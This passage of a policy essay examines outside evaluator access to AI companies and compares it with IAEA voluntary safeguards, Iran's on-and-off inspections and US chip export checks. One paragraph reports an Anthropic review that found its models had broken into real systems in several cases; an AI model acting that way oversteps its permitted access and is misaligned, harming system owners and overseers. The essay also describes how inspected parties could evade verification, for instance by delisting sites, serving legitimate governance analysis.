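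The dates do make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask each signatory to name its auditor. A company that couldn't would embarrass itself and the White House, which published the deadlines. But a company could largely avoid that embarrassment by hiring a weak auditor under a narrow contract.

### Why companies let evaluators in

Anthropic's stated reason is credibility. It says it wants to be publicly accountable, but some relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. An evaluator can read such information and give the public a reasoned conclusion. Altman likewise said in November that outside opinions on safety would become more important and valuable. Customers are another likely audience, since Anthropic advertises Accenture's experience in helping businesses adopt AI. Investors are probably an audience too, because Anthropic was preparing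 to sell shares to the public when it made these arrangements.

A company that wants credibility will give auditors and evaluators the most access while customers, investors or officials are watching. It has less reason to keep giving access once a share sale is over or the public has lost interest. It may also end access earlier if it expects the next report to damage trust in the company more than a refusal would.

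Evaluators also find things that companies want to know. Anthropic describes one case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had searched about 141,000 records of its models' behaviour for cases in which the models had broken into real systems, and found three. While gathering records to share with METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth case. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Preparing for the outside check was useful to the company before the check began. A company that wants such findings will keep evaluators who help its engineers, but may lose patience with those whose work mainly informs outsiders.

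Granting access may also help companies forestall a law. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. If a company signed for that reason, it should lose interest once the threat of legislation disappears. Anthropic is a partial exception, because Amodei has published principles for AI safety legislation that include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. A company that already restrains itself can gain from a law that also restrains its rivals.

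### Why they hold things back

Companies can grant outside access in one case while refusing it in another. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September, the month of Amodei's pledge, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British government's AI Security Institute.

Trade secrets are the best-documented reason for withholding information. Anthropic cited them when redacting METR's evidence and again when refusing Parliament. It most closely protects information about how it improves its models and how quickly. As AI speeds up research, those details will become more valuable to competitors and more important to a verifier, so access to them is likely to shrink as competition tightens.

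Security is also a legitimate concern, because each evaluator is another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May had tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near-misses. If secrets were stolen from any evaluator, every company would have a good reason to suspend access, and some might use the theft as an excuse.

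An outside evaluator's findings could become evidence in a lawsuit against the company, so the company's lawyers have reason to narrow access after an accident, when outsiders most need to know what happened. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still widened its access after the attack, which suggests that public pressure can outweigh the legal concern, at least for a while.

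Delays from outside evaluation will probably cause trouble closer to a launch, because a company that rushes its own tests is unlikely to wait for someone else's. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

No company gives embarrassment as a reason for restricting evaluators, but the contracts include terms to guard against it. Apollo's rule against redacting a finding because it is unfavourable suggests that Apollo thinks a company might try. Access is most at risk when an evaluator is about to contradict something the company has said in public.

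### Can a company's own auditor act as a verifier?

None of these arrangements is verification in the strict sense, because the company chooses the evaluator and limits what it can examine or publish. They can still produce useful evidence. An evaluator that criticises a company risks losing access, so its criticism should be taken seriously. A favourable report is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have found nothing wrong, it may have softened its conclusions, or the company may have kept it away from the problem.

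Evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when the companies don't pay them. METR took no money from Anthropic but noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

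Large public companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires them to have an audit, so a company that dismisses one auditor has to find another. An AI company that dismisses METR has no duty to replace it. Pooled funding of the kind Anthropic favours would remove the fee from the company's control, but the company could still refuse evaluators access.

The right to report a refusal is more promising. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A wider agreement could require every evaluator to do the same, and to announce immediately if a company ended its access early. Governments could then treat a sudden dismissal as a warning, even if they never learned the reason for it.

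This would help governments that already trust the evaluator. A rival government would want to see the evidence, which Anthropic has so far refused to share even with a parliamentary committee in a friendly country. The rival would also want to know about any computing the company had not declared, and none of these evaluators is responsible for finding it.

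## The nuclear powers' voluntary offers to the IAEA

Governments already rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect privately owned plants in other countries. The IAEA uses accounts, seals, cameras and visits, together called safeguards, to check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty, but all five have signed voluntary offer agreements that let the IAEA apply safeguards to some of their civil plants.

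Under these agreements, governments admitted inspectors they could have kept out. The companies that ran the plants had much less say, so the agreements are a weaker precedent for access by company consent than they appear.

### A complaint about unequal burdens

During the 1967 NPT negotiations, Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected to the planned safeguards. They feared that inspections would disrupt their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states faced no inspections. By late that year the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

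On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson replied that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. These offers helped win over the main industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan said publicly that the offers were very important.

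The offers were meant to provide equal treatment. According to its preamble, the American agreement was intended to show other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The inspectors were not asked to uncover American weapons work, which the NPT did not forbid and Johnson's offer expressly excluded.

In 1970 and 1971, a committee of nearly 50 governments worked out how safeguards would operate under the NPT. It recognised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting them all, as equal treatment required, would double the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed fully inspecting only those American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition. Japan, Italy and West Germany endorsed the idea. They had wanted their competitors to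 face inspections too, and a well-chosen sample was enough for that, though it would not have been enough to find out whether the United States was hiding something.

### What the American agreement provides

The United States signed its agreement with the IAEA in November 1977, and the agreement entered into force on 9 December 1980. Article 1 requires the US government to give the IAEA a list of facilities with no direct national security significance. The government alone decides which facilities to add to this eligible-facilities list and which to remove.

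Article 2 lets the IAEA choose which of the listed facilities to inspect, so the US government cannot steer inspectors towards a plant it has prepared for them. In choosing, the IAEA must take into account the government's duty to treat similar American firms alike. Article 3 requires the IAEA to follow the same procedures it uses at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. The government can object to individual inspectors under Article 9, but if repeated objections hinder inspections, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, can take up the matter.

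The government also has broad rights to end safeguards on particular material or facilities. Under Article 12, it may move nuclear material from an inspected facility to a place that is not on the list, provided it tells the IAEA in advance. Safeguards on the material stop when it leaves, and the agreement does not limit what the government may then do with it. Under Article 34, the government may take a facility off the list at any time. It must normally tell the IAEA beforehand when this will happen and how much nuclear material the facility holds, but it can skip the advance notice in "exceptional circumstances", which the article does not define.

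Because of these rights, inspectors in the United States look for material that has left an inspected plant in a way the agreement does not allow, whereas in a non-nuclear-weapon state they look for material diverted to weapons. The US government could send uranium from a civil plant to a weapons programme without breaking the agreement, as long as it followed the procedure.

If the Board finds that the United States has broken the agreement, Article 18 lets it demand a remedy. If none follows within a reasonable time, the Board can use the measures in the IAEA's Statute, which include a report to the United Nations Security Council. The United States has a veto there, so the penalty would probably be mostly diplomatic. Article 21 sends most other disputes to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. Neither side can block the process by refusing to appoint an arbitrator, because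 the president of the International Court of Justice can then make the appointment. The United States made the offer largely for Japan's benefit, but only the United States and the IAEA can start an arbitration, so Japan would have to work through the IAEA.

The agreement lasts as long as the United States belongs to the NPT, unless it is terminated under Article 26. Under that article, either side may ask for changes to keep the agreement serving its original purpose, and if they cannot agree, either may terminate it on six months' notice. These terms are firmer than any publicly known terms of CAISI's agreements with AI companies. However, the government can end access to any one plant much faster by removing it from the list.

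Under Article 5, the IAEA may not share its findings with any state, except for what its Board needs. It may publish even summary information about the nuclear material only if the United States agrees. A foreign government therefore has to trust the inspectors' conclusion, much as the public has to trust METR's conclusion when Anthropic redacts the evidence.

### How many plants the IAEA inspected

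The first American list named more than 200 facilities, some privately run and others belonging to the Department of Energy. In early 1981 the IAEA selected three for full inspection: two commercial power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel. It chose two more fuel plants under a protocol to the agreement, which lets it require a facility to submit design information and accounts without undergoing routine inspections. Until 1988 the IAEA moved full inspections to a different fuel plant and two different reactors about every two years.

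The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants in the United States, says more than 250 of its licensees' facilities are eligible for IAEA inspection. By the NRC's count, the IAEA selected and inspected 13 facilities between 1980 and 2005. Six were power reactors, five made low-enriched fuel, and two were projects to dilute highly enriched uranium. As of December 2020, another four were sending reports to the IAEA under the protocol.

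Only about one in twenty eligible licensees received inspectors over 25 years. A typical American reactor operator had a much lighter burden than a Japanese one, whose plant was always under safeguards. American fuel manufacturers were treated more like their foreign competitors. By the end of 1984 the IAEA had selected every commercial American plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting. These were probably the plants that foreign competitors cared about most.

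The Portsmouth centrifuge plant was a harder test, because centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. The United States added the plant to its list in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it the next month. For almost two years, inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls without warning, though only a limited number of times. The Department of Energy cancelled the project in June 1985, and the government took the plant off the list after the nuclear material had left in July.

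Portsmouth shows that a government can give inspectors surprise access to very sensitive technology. The access ended for an ordinary reason, and the State Department's account doesn't suggest that the government was hiding anything. But the government could have removed the plant from inspection just as easily if it had wanted the centrifuges for weapons work.

The United States later used the agreement in a way its drafters had not planned. In September 1993 President Clinton promised to let the IAEA safeguard nuclear material that the military no longer needed, partly to show that the United States would not reverse its disarmament. The IAEA then safeguarded highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Inspectors could confirm that the material was still there, but the agreement itself allowed the government to take it back.

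### How the other four compare

All five states have also signed an Additional Protocol, a supplement that gives the IAEA more information and sometimes "complementary access", meaning visits to more places. The table shows what was under safeguards in 2024 and how far complementary access extends, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026).

| State | Facilities under safeguards in 2024 | Complementary access |
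|---|---|---|
| United States | One storage site | Similar to that in non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Britain | One enrichment plant, two storage sites | Limited |
| France | One fuel plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Limited |
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | None |
| Russia | One storage site | None |

The number of sites under safeguards is a poor measure of how much a state has offered. The United States and Russia each had only one. *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (Hiroshima for Global Peace, 2024) notes that the United States and Britain make all their civil facilities eligible. Russia and China have opened their facilities to safeguards to a more limited extent. The IAEA's choice of sites and its budget explain much of the low American figure.

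The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in the five states, but France and Britain release some figures. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024. Inspectors made ten visits to three of them, at La Hague, Georges Besse and Marcoule, which took 61 person-days in total. Britain's nuclear regulator reported 37 IAEA inspections in its annual report for 2024.

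Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, also inspects every French facility that holds civil nuclear material. It inspected British plants too until Britain left the European Union. To prepare for leaving, the British government introduced a bill in October 2017 to create a domestic safeguards system, and promised that the IAEA would keep its right to inspect all civil nuclear facilities. Britain's offer to the IAEA was voluntary, but the government still needed a domestic law to keep it working.

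According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, the selection of plants was the same in 2016 as in 2024, except that the 2016 selection also included a Chinese research reactor. In 2025 the non-aligned countries, a large group of mostly developing states, again called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their civil nuclear activities.

### What the IAEA's yearly statement means

In its safeguards statement for 2024, the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of undeclared withdrawals of safeguarded material in any of the five states. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, the IAEA concluded that this material had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow.

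Because of the word "or", the conclusion would still be true if a state had taken all the safeguarded material out of a selected plant and used it in weapons, provided that it had followed the agreed procedure. The conclusion covers only plants that the state made eligible and the IAEA then selected, so it does not show whether the state has undeclared material elsewhere or what happens at its other civil plants.

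The statement for 2022 added that there had been no withdrawals from the selected facilities in France, Russia and Britain. That sentence omitted China and the United States, so both probably had withdrawals, all of them permitted. These may not have been for military use, since a shipment of fuel to a plant outside the list could count as a withdrawal. The statement for 2024 does not separate the five states in this way.

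The IAEA can draw stronger conclusions about other countries. In 2024 it concluded that declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 31 states that had comprehensive agreements but no Additional Protocol. That conclusion has no exception for material lawfully withdrawn from safeguards. Where a country also has an Additional Protocol in force and the evidence is good enough, the IAEA can extend its conclusion to all nuclear material in the country. It cannot do this for a nuclear-weapon state, however cooperative the state is, because a voluntary offer agreement does not provide for checking all of the state's nuclear material.

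### Compulsory for the companies

An American company cannot choose whether to take part in its government's offer. The eCFR's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, Part 75 of the federal nuclear regulations, makes the offer binding on licensees. Once the NRC notifies a company in writing that its facility is subject to IAEA safeguards, the company must describe the plant's design, keep detailed accounts of its nuclear material and allow any IAEA inspection that the NRC has approved. Inspectors may examine records, take independent measurements and attach seals to containers.

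The company has some influence over the details. It can tell the NRC that an inspection would unduly interfere with its work, and it can comment on the document that sets out how the IAEA will inspect its plant. But the United States and the IAEA settle the final text. The NRC then amends the company's licence to match. If the company objects, the NRC can impose the amendment by order.

A company that refuses inspectors risks a court injunction, a civil penalty and the loss of its licence. Many of the rules, including the basic duty to admit inspectors, also carry criminal penalties for wilful violations. The criminal penalties do not apply to the rules that implement the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access when it took effect in 2009. The NRC's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists among the additions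 short-notice access to every building on the site of a selected facility, and information about research and manufacturing related to nuclear fuel.

The rules also protect trade secrets. A company can ask the NRC not to send especially sensitive information to the IAEA. If the NRC agrees, it names a place where inspectors can read the information without taking it away. AI companies have similar worries about their code and training methods, and this approach could address some of them. The important difference from Anthropic's arrangement with METR is that a public authority decides whether to grant the company's request for secrecy.

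An IAEA inspection does not require the company's consent, and the company cannot admit inspectors on its own authority. It must keep out anyone who claims to represent the IAEA until the NRC has confirmed that person's credentials, and an NRC employee accompanies the inspectors throughout.

### Why a company's consent is different

The voluntary offers are good evidence that a government will sometimes accept inspections it could refuse, but much weaker evidence that a company will. The American government gained support for a treaty it wanted, while nuclear companies bore most of the disruption and the risk to their secrets. An AI company deciding for itself would weigh these against its own benefits and might well refuse.

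The American agreement also relied on an existing licensing system. Article 9 requires the United States to make sure inspectors can do their work, and the government could meet this duty because nuclear plants already needed its permission to operate. The federal government does not require a licence to train or release an AI model. If it offered to open American AI companies to international inspectors, it would have to persuade each company or obtain new legal powers. Otherwise a company could refuse, and the government could not provide the access it had promised.

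An AI company could still copy parts of the agreement by listing its data centres, letting a verifier choose which to visit, and giving notice before moving chips elsewhere or taking a site off the list. This would be better than the company choosing the site and date of each visit, because it would have to keep every listed site ready for inspection. The verifier would also know when a site had left the scheme, though not necessarily why.

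But a copy would also let the inspected party decide what is on the list, which is the agreement's main weakness. This did little harm in the nuclear case, because the inspections were meant to share a burden and everyone knew that the United States had weapons programmes outside the scheme. It would be serious in an agreement that capped the size of training runs, because a company could exceed the cap at an unlisted data centre, or take a listed one off the list before starting.

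The parity argument carries over to AI, though it favours legal compulsion more than consent. An AI company may object, as Japan did in 1967, that inspections would slow it down and expose its secrets while its rivals carried on as before. Johnson could answer Japan because his government had the power to make American nuclear companies accept inspectors. An AI company can agree to admit inspectors, but it has no way to make its competitors do the same.

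## Iran's voluntary application of the Additional Protocol

Unlike the five nuclear-weapon states, Iran has to accept IAEA safeguards, and it has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. In practice, that agreement gives inspectors access to little beyond the plants Iran has declared. The Additional Protocol would give them wider access, but the NPT does not require states to accept it. Iran has applied the Protocol twice without ratifying it, from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and stopped each time when it was no longer getting what it wanted in return.

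### The bargain of 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had hidden from the IAEA. The IAEA investigated, and in September 2003 its Board of Governors called on Iran to sign and apply the Protocol. A month later Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment, sign and apply the Protocol, and cooperate with the investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), the Board held off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, because of this agreement. Iran signed the Protocol on 18 December 2003 but has never ratified it.

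The arrangement lasted just over two years. Information Iran supplied after the October deal helped reveal secret nuclear work, some of which had violated its safeguards agreement. In August 2005, under a new president, Iran resumed converting uranium, and in September the Board found it in non-compliance. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. Two days later, Iran announced it would stop applying the Protocol.

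By then Iran had little reason to continue. It had cooperated partly to avoid being referred to the Security Council, but its own disclosures had strengthened the case for referral. Its decision to stop applying the Protocol did lasting harm to the investigation. In 2008 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that without the Protocol and similar measures, his inspectors could not make progress in checking whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material.

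### Provisional application under the nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. On 16 January 2016 it began applying the Protocol again, this time "provisionally" under Article 17(b) (IAEA, 2021).

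A state that applies a treaty provisionally follows its rules before completing the steps that bring it into force. This is useful when an agreement is urgent and a parliament is slow. But the state can usually stop by giving notice, because it is not yet a full party. If Iran had ratified the Protocol, it would have had to break a treaty in force to end the access it gave inspectors. Instead it sent the IAEA a letter on 15 February 2021 and stopped applying the Protocol on 23 February.

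The IAEA had learned a great deal in the meantime. Its inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily on request. They continuously watched stored centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to its nuclear limits for another year and then began to exceed them, but it did not cut inspections. As late as November 2020, the IAEA had seen no change in Iran's cooperation. In December, Iran passed the "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests", a law that required an end to inspections beyond the safeguards agreement. According to Crisis Group, Iran's envoy to the IAEA said explicitly the following February that Iran would resume all the voluntary measures if the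 United States effectively lifted its sanctions.

### Did Iran have a right to stop?

Iran relied on two paragraphs of the JCPOA to justify reducing its compliance. Paragraph 26 records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 allowed Iran to take a complaint about the other parties to a Joint Commission, and to treat the commission's failure to resolve it as grounds to stop too. Iran's president cited paragraph 26 in May 2019, when Iran began to cut back. In January 2020 the foreign minister, Javad Zarif, wrote that Iran had exhausted the dispute procedure through a series of formal letters.

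Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, disagreed. In January 2020 they began their own dispute over Iran's breaches, and in November they said they did not accept that Iran was entitled to reduce its compliance. They could point out that paragraph 26 only records what Iran said it would do, which is not quite the same as the other parties agreeing that Iran may do it.

The US government, however, agreed with Iran on this point. The Congressional Research Service quotes its view that the JCPOA's terms let Iran stop performing commitments once the United States had reimposed sanctions. The United States had good reason to prefer the European reading, so its view carries some weight. Iran probably had the better argument about measures it had accepted only as part of the deal.

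Nobody had the authority to settle whether Iran was complying. The Joint Commission did not decide the matter, and each government reached its own conclusion. The inspectors lost their access while the legal dispute was still going on.

### The rule Iran could not suspend

In a letter of February 2021, Iran listed eight "voluntary transparency measures" that it would stop. One of them, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to give the IAEA design information about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build the plant. An older version normally allowed the state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified rule was not voluntary, because Iran had accepted it in 2003 as part of the detailed arrangements under its safeguards agreement, and Article 39 of that agreement allows changes to them only with the IAEA's consent.

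Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, replied the next day that Iran could not change the rule unilaterally and that the agreement contained no mechanism for suspending it. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) sets out the exchange.

Iran stopped following the rule anyway, as it had in 2007, when it went back to the older version. It later used the 2007 change to argue that it had owed the IAEA no earlier notice of the Fordow enrichment plant, which it kept secret until September 2009. The IAEA's legal adviser judged in 2009 that withholding design information was inconsistent with Iran's obligations, but found it difficult to conclude that this alone breached the safeguards agreement. The Board never formally found Iran non-compliant over it.

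So a binding rule did not get the IAEA its information, but it left Iran no lawful way to stop complying, and the IAEA has demanded compliance ever since. The IAEA had no legal basis for such a demand under the Protocol in 2021, and could only try to persuade Iran to continue some of the monitoring.

Iran's failure to give early notice of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan still matters. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when Israel attacked Iran that morning. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If Iran had reported the plant when it decided to build it, inspectors would probably have seen it before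 the war.

### How the IAEA lost track of the centrifuges

Inspectors try to keep an unbroken record of where material and equipment are, which they call continuity of knowledge. On 11 February 2021 Grossi warned Iran that if monitoring stopped, the IAEA might never recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, flew to Tehran and negotiated a temporary arrangement. Under the IAEA's *Joint statement by the Vice-President of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the agency would continue its "necessary" monitoring for up to three months. Its cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings. Iran's envoy said in IRNA's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) that Iran would hand over the data if it returned to its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, after the United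 States had lifted all its sanctions. Otherwise Iran would delete all the data at the end of the third month. In May the two sides extended the arrangement to 24 June, and the IAEA understood that Iran would continue to store the data after that.

On 23 June 2021 an attack damaged IAEA equipment at Karaj, where Iran made centrifuge parts, and Iran removed the four cameras there. In September Iran agreed to let inspectors service their equipment and replace the storage media. It then admitted them everywhere except the Karaj workshop. Iran's envoy said that the agreement did not cover Karaj, which Iranian authorities were still investigating, but Grossi reported that it excluded no location. The IAEA did not install new cameras in the workshop until December. The workshop had by then gone unmonitored for about six months, so the record would have had a gap even if Iran had handed over every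 recording.

In June 2022 the Board passed a resolution about uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The dispute concerned Iran's compulsory safeguards and did not involve the centrifuge workshops. Iran nevertheless responded by having the IAEA remove all the monitoring equipment it had installed for the nuclear deal. The IAEA reinstalled some cameras in the workshops under a joint statement in March 2023, but by that November Grossi told the Board that progress had stopped.

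The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the date on which inspectors last verified each part of the programme. It also distinguishes between knowledge that they might recover and knowledge that they will not:

| What the IAEA was tracking | Last verified | Can it recover the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 | No |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 | No |
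| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | No |
| Enriched uranium stockpile | May 2025 | Possibly, if inspectors return soon |

Inspectors who returned to Iran could check its enriched uranium against earlier measurements, but they have no such baseline for its centrifuges. Iran declared the uranium, and the IAEA had measured nearly all of the most dangerous part of it before the war. Inspectors could count the centrifuges that Iran showed them, but they couldn't work out how many it had made since 2021 or where the rest had gone. In June 2026 Grossi reported again that this knowledge "cannot be restored".

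### The compulsory inspections stop too

After Iran stopped applying the Protocol, its safeguards agreement remained in force, and the IAEA kept inspecting Iran's declared plants under that agreement for more than four years. IAEA inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June 2025.

Two days later the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined later that month. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran.

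Iran did let inspectors back into some facilities, and by February 2026 they had visited every undamaged one at least once except for one power plant, according to JNS's *IAEA unable to verify Iran halted enrichment after war*. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and since then the IAEA has inspected only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, but the agency cannot say where it is now. Grossi has said that this amount could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

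At the Board's November 2026 meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Iran also argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and that talks cannot proceed while President Trump threatens further attacks. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential.

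Some of this is reasonable, since the attacks did originally stop the inspections and a government at war has cause to worry about who will read inspectors' notes. But Iran reported several attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, and the IAEA inspected the plant there in June and again in September, so danger alone cannot explain why Iran lets inspectors visit Bushehr but none of the undamaged research reactors. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

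Legal duty has therefore failed in Iran as well, although it took a war to stop the compulsory inspections, and Iran ended its application of the Protocol with just a letter. Breaching the legal duty also had consequences that dropping the Protocol in 2021 did not. The Board could declare a breach, and the IAEA can refuse to certify that Iran has diverted no nuclear material. In September 2025 a mechanism in the nuclear deal restored the Security Council's old resolutions, which also call on Iran to apply the Protocol. Iran, Russia and China dispute that these resolutions are back in force, and the resolutions have not reopened any site to inspectors.

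This failure is a poor guide to what a law could do about an AI company. Other governments can pressure Iran only from outside, through sanctions or force, whereas a company operates under a government whose courts and police can fine it, search its offices or shut it down.

### Access as a bargaining chip

Iran's record gives some support to offering benefits in exchange for access. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted five years of monitoring that no treaty obliged it to accept, and the monitoring continued for almost three years after the United States ended its part of the deal. An AI verifier offered five years of similar access to the leading companies would be wrong to refuse it because it might end.

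The IAEA did not control the reward for Iran's cooperation. Iran was keeping to the deal when the United States left it, and the inspectors had done nothing wrong, yet they eventually lost their access because of a quarrel between governments. An evaluator inside an AI company could lose access in the same way if the company had let it in to win favourable treatment from an administration that later changed its mind.

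Iran also learned to respond to criticism by withdrawing access. It stopped applying the Protocol two days after the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, had cameras removed after the Board's June 2022 resolution, and ended the Cairo agreement the day the Board passed another resolution in November 2025. Whenever the Board considered a complaint about Iran's binding duties, it had to weigh the risk of losing voluntary access.

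The 2021 stopgap gave Iran something new to bargain with, because Iran held the recordings and could offer them in exchange for sanctions relief or threaten to delete them. An access agreement with an AI company could avoid this by having an outside custodian hold the activity logs from the company's chips, encrypted if necessary, and by barring the company from erasing them during a dispute. It could also require several months' notice before monitoring stops, to give the verifier time for a final count. These terms would protect the record only up to the day the company ended monitoring. If the company then kept inspectors out for a year, they could count its chips when they returned, but they might never find out what the chips had been used for during that year.

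## Access conditions attached to exports of AI chips

The US government decides which foreign buyers may have the most advanced AI chips and also inspects those buyers. If a buyer turns the inspectors away, the government can stop the sales. This puts it in a stronger position than the IAEA, which did not control the sanctions relief that kept its inspectors in Iran.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for exports of sensitive goods. The licensing system is run by its Bureau of Industry and Security, whose directive led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. The Bureau may visit buyers to carry out end-use checks. Before granting a licence, it may check that the buyer is genuine. After delivery, it may check that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as promised.

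The buyer has a real choice, because American officials have no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia or China without permission. A buyer can refuse them entry and keep the chips it already has. But it may then be unable to get more, which would be very costly for a cloud company whose customers want each new generation of Nvidia chips. The threat is weaker against a buyer that has all the chips it needs or can get them elsewhere.

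### End-use checks in China

American officials began these checks in China after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. Most of the first hundred checks were on high-performance computers, so the method has a long history with computing hardware.

The checks also depended on the Chinese government, which frustrated them for years, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on procedures for the visits. The official summary, *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004), mentions a mechanism for consulting on any other problems. By October, a senior Commerce official was telling reporters that the visits had become more routine. The ministry later took on a larger role before sales as well, when a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007)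 required its statement about the buyer for most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000.

An inspection therefore needed the consent of both the company and its government. A Chinese company willing to admit inspectors could still miss its check because officials in Beijing had not scheduled it.

*Export Controls* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Commerce Department also made post-delivery checks on few of the exports it licensed to countries of concern such as China, India and Russia. More than a quarter of the 26,340 export licences the department approved in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 were for such countries. GAO concluded that the checks gave only limited assurance that buyers were using the goods properly.

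On 7 October 2022 the Bureau set deadlines for governments that obstruct checks. According to JD Supra, if a check does not take place within 60 days of the Bureau's request, the Bureau starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. If the host government's obstruction caused that listing and continues for another 60 days, the Bureau starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes that for companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period began immediately.

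The Unverified List is mostly a nuisance. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions when they deal with a listed company, and they must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. The Entity List is much more serious, because exporters need a licence for whatever goods the listing specifies, and the government can refuse it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 31 Chinese organisations to the list, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities. It also removed nine other Chinese organisations after the Bureau verified them.

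Missing a deadline starts a process in which a committee of officials from several departments decides whether to put the company on the Entity List, so the penalty is not automatic. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

### Does an automatic penalty make consent work?

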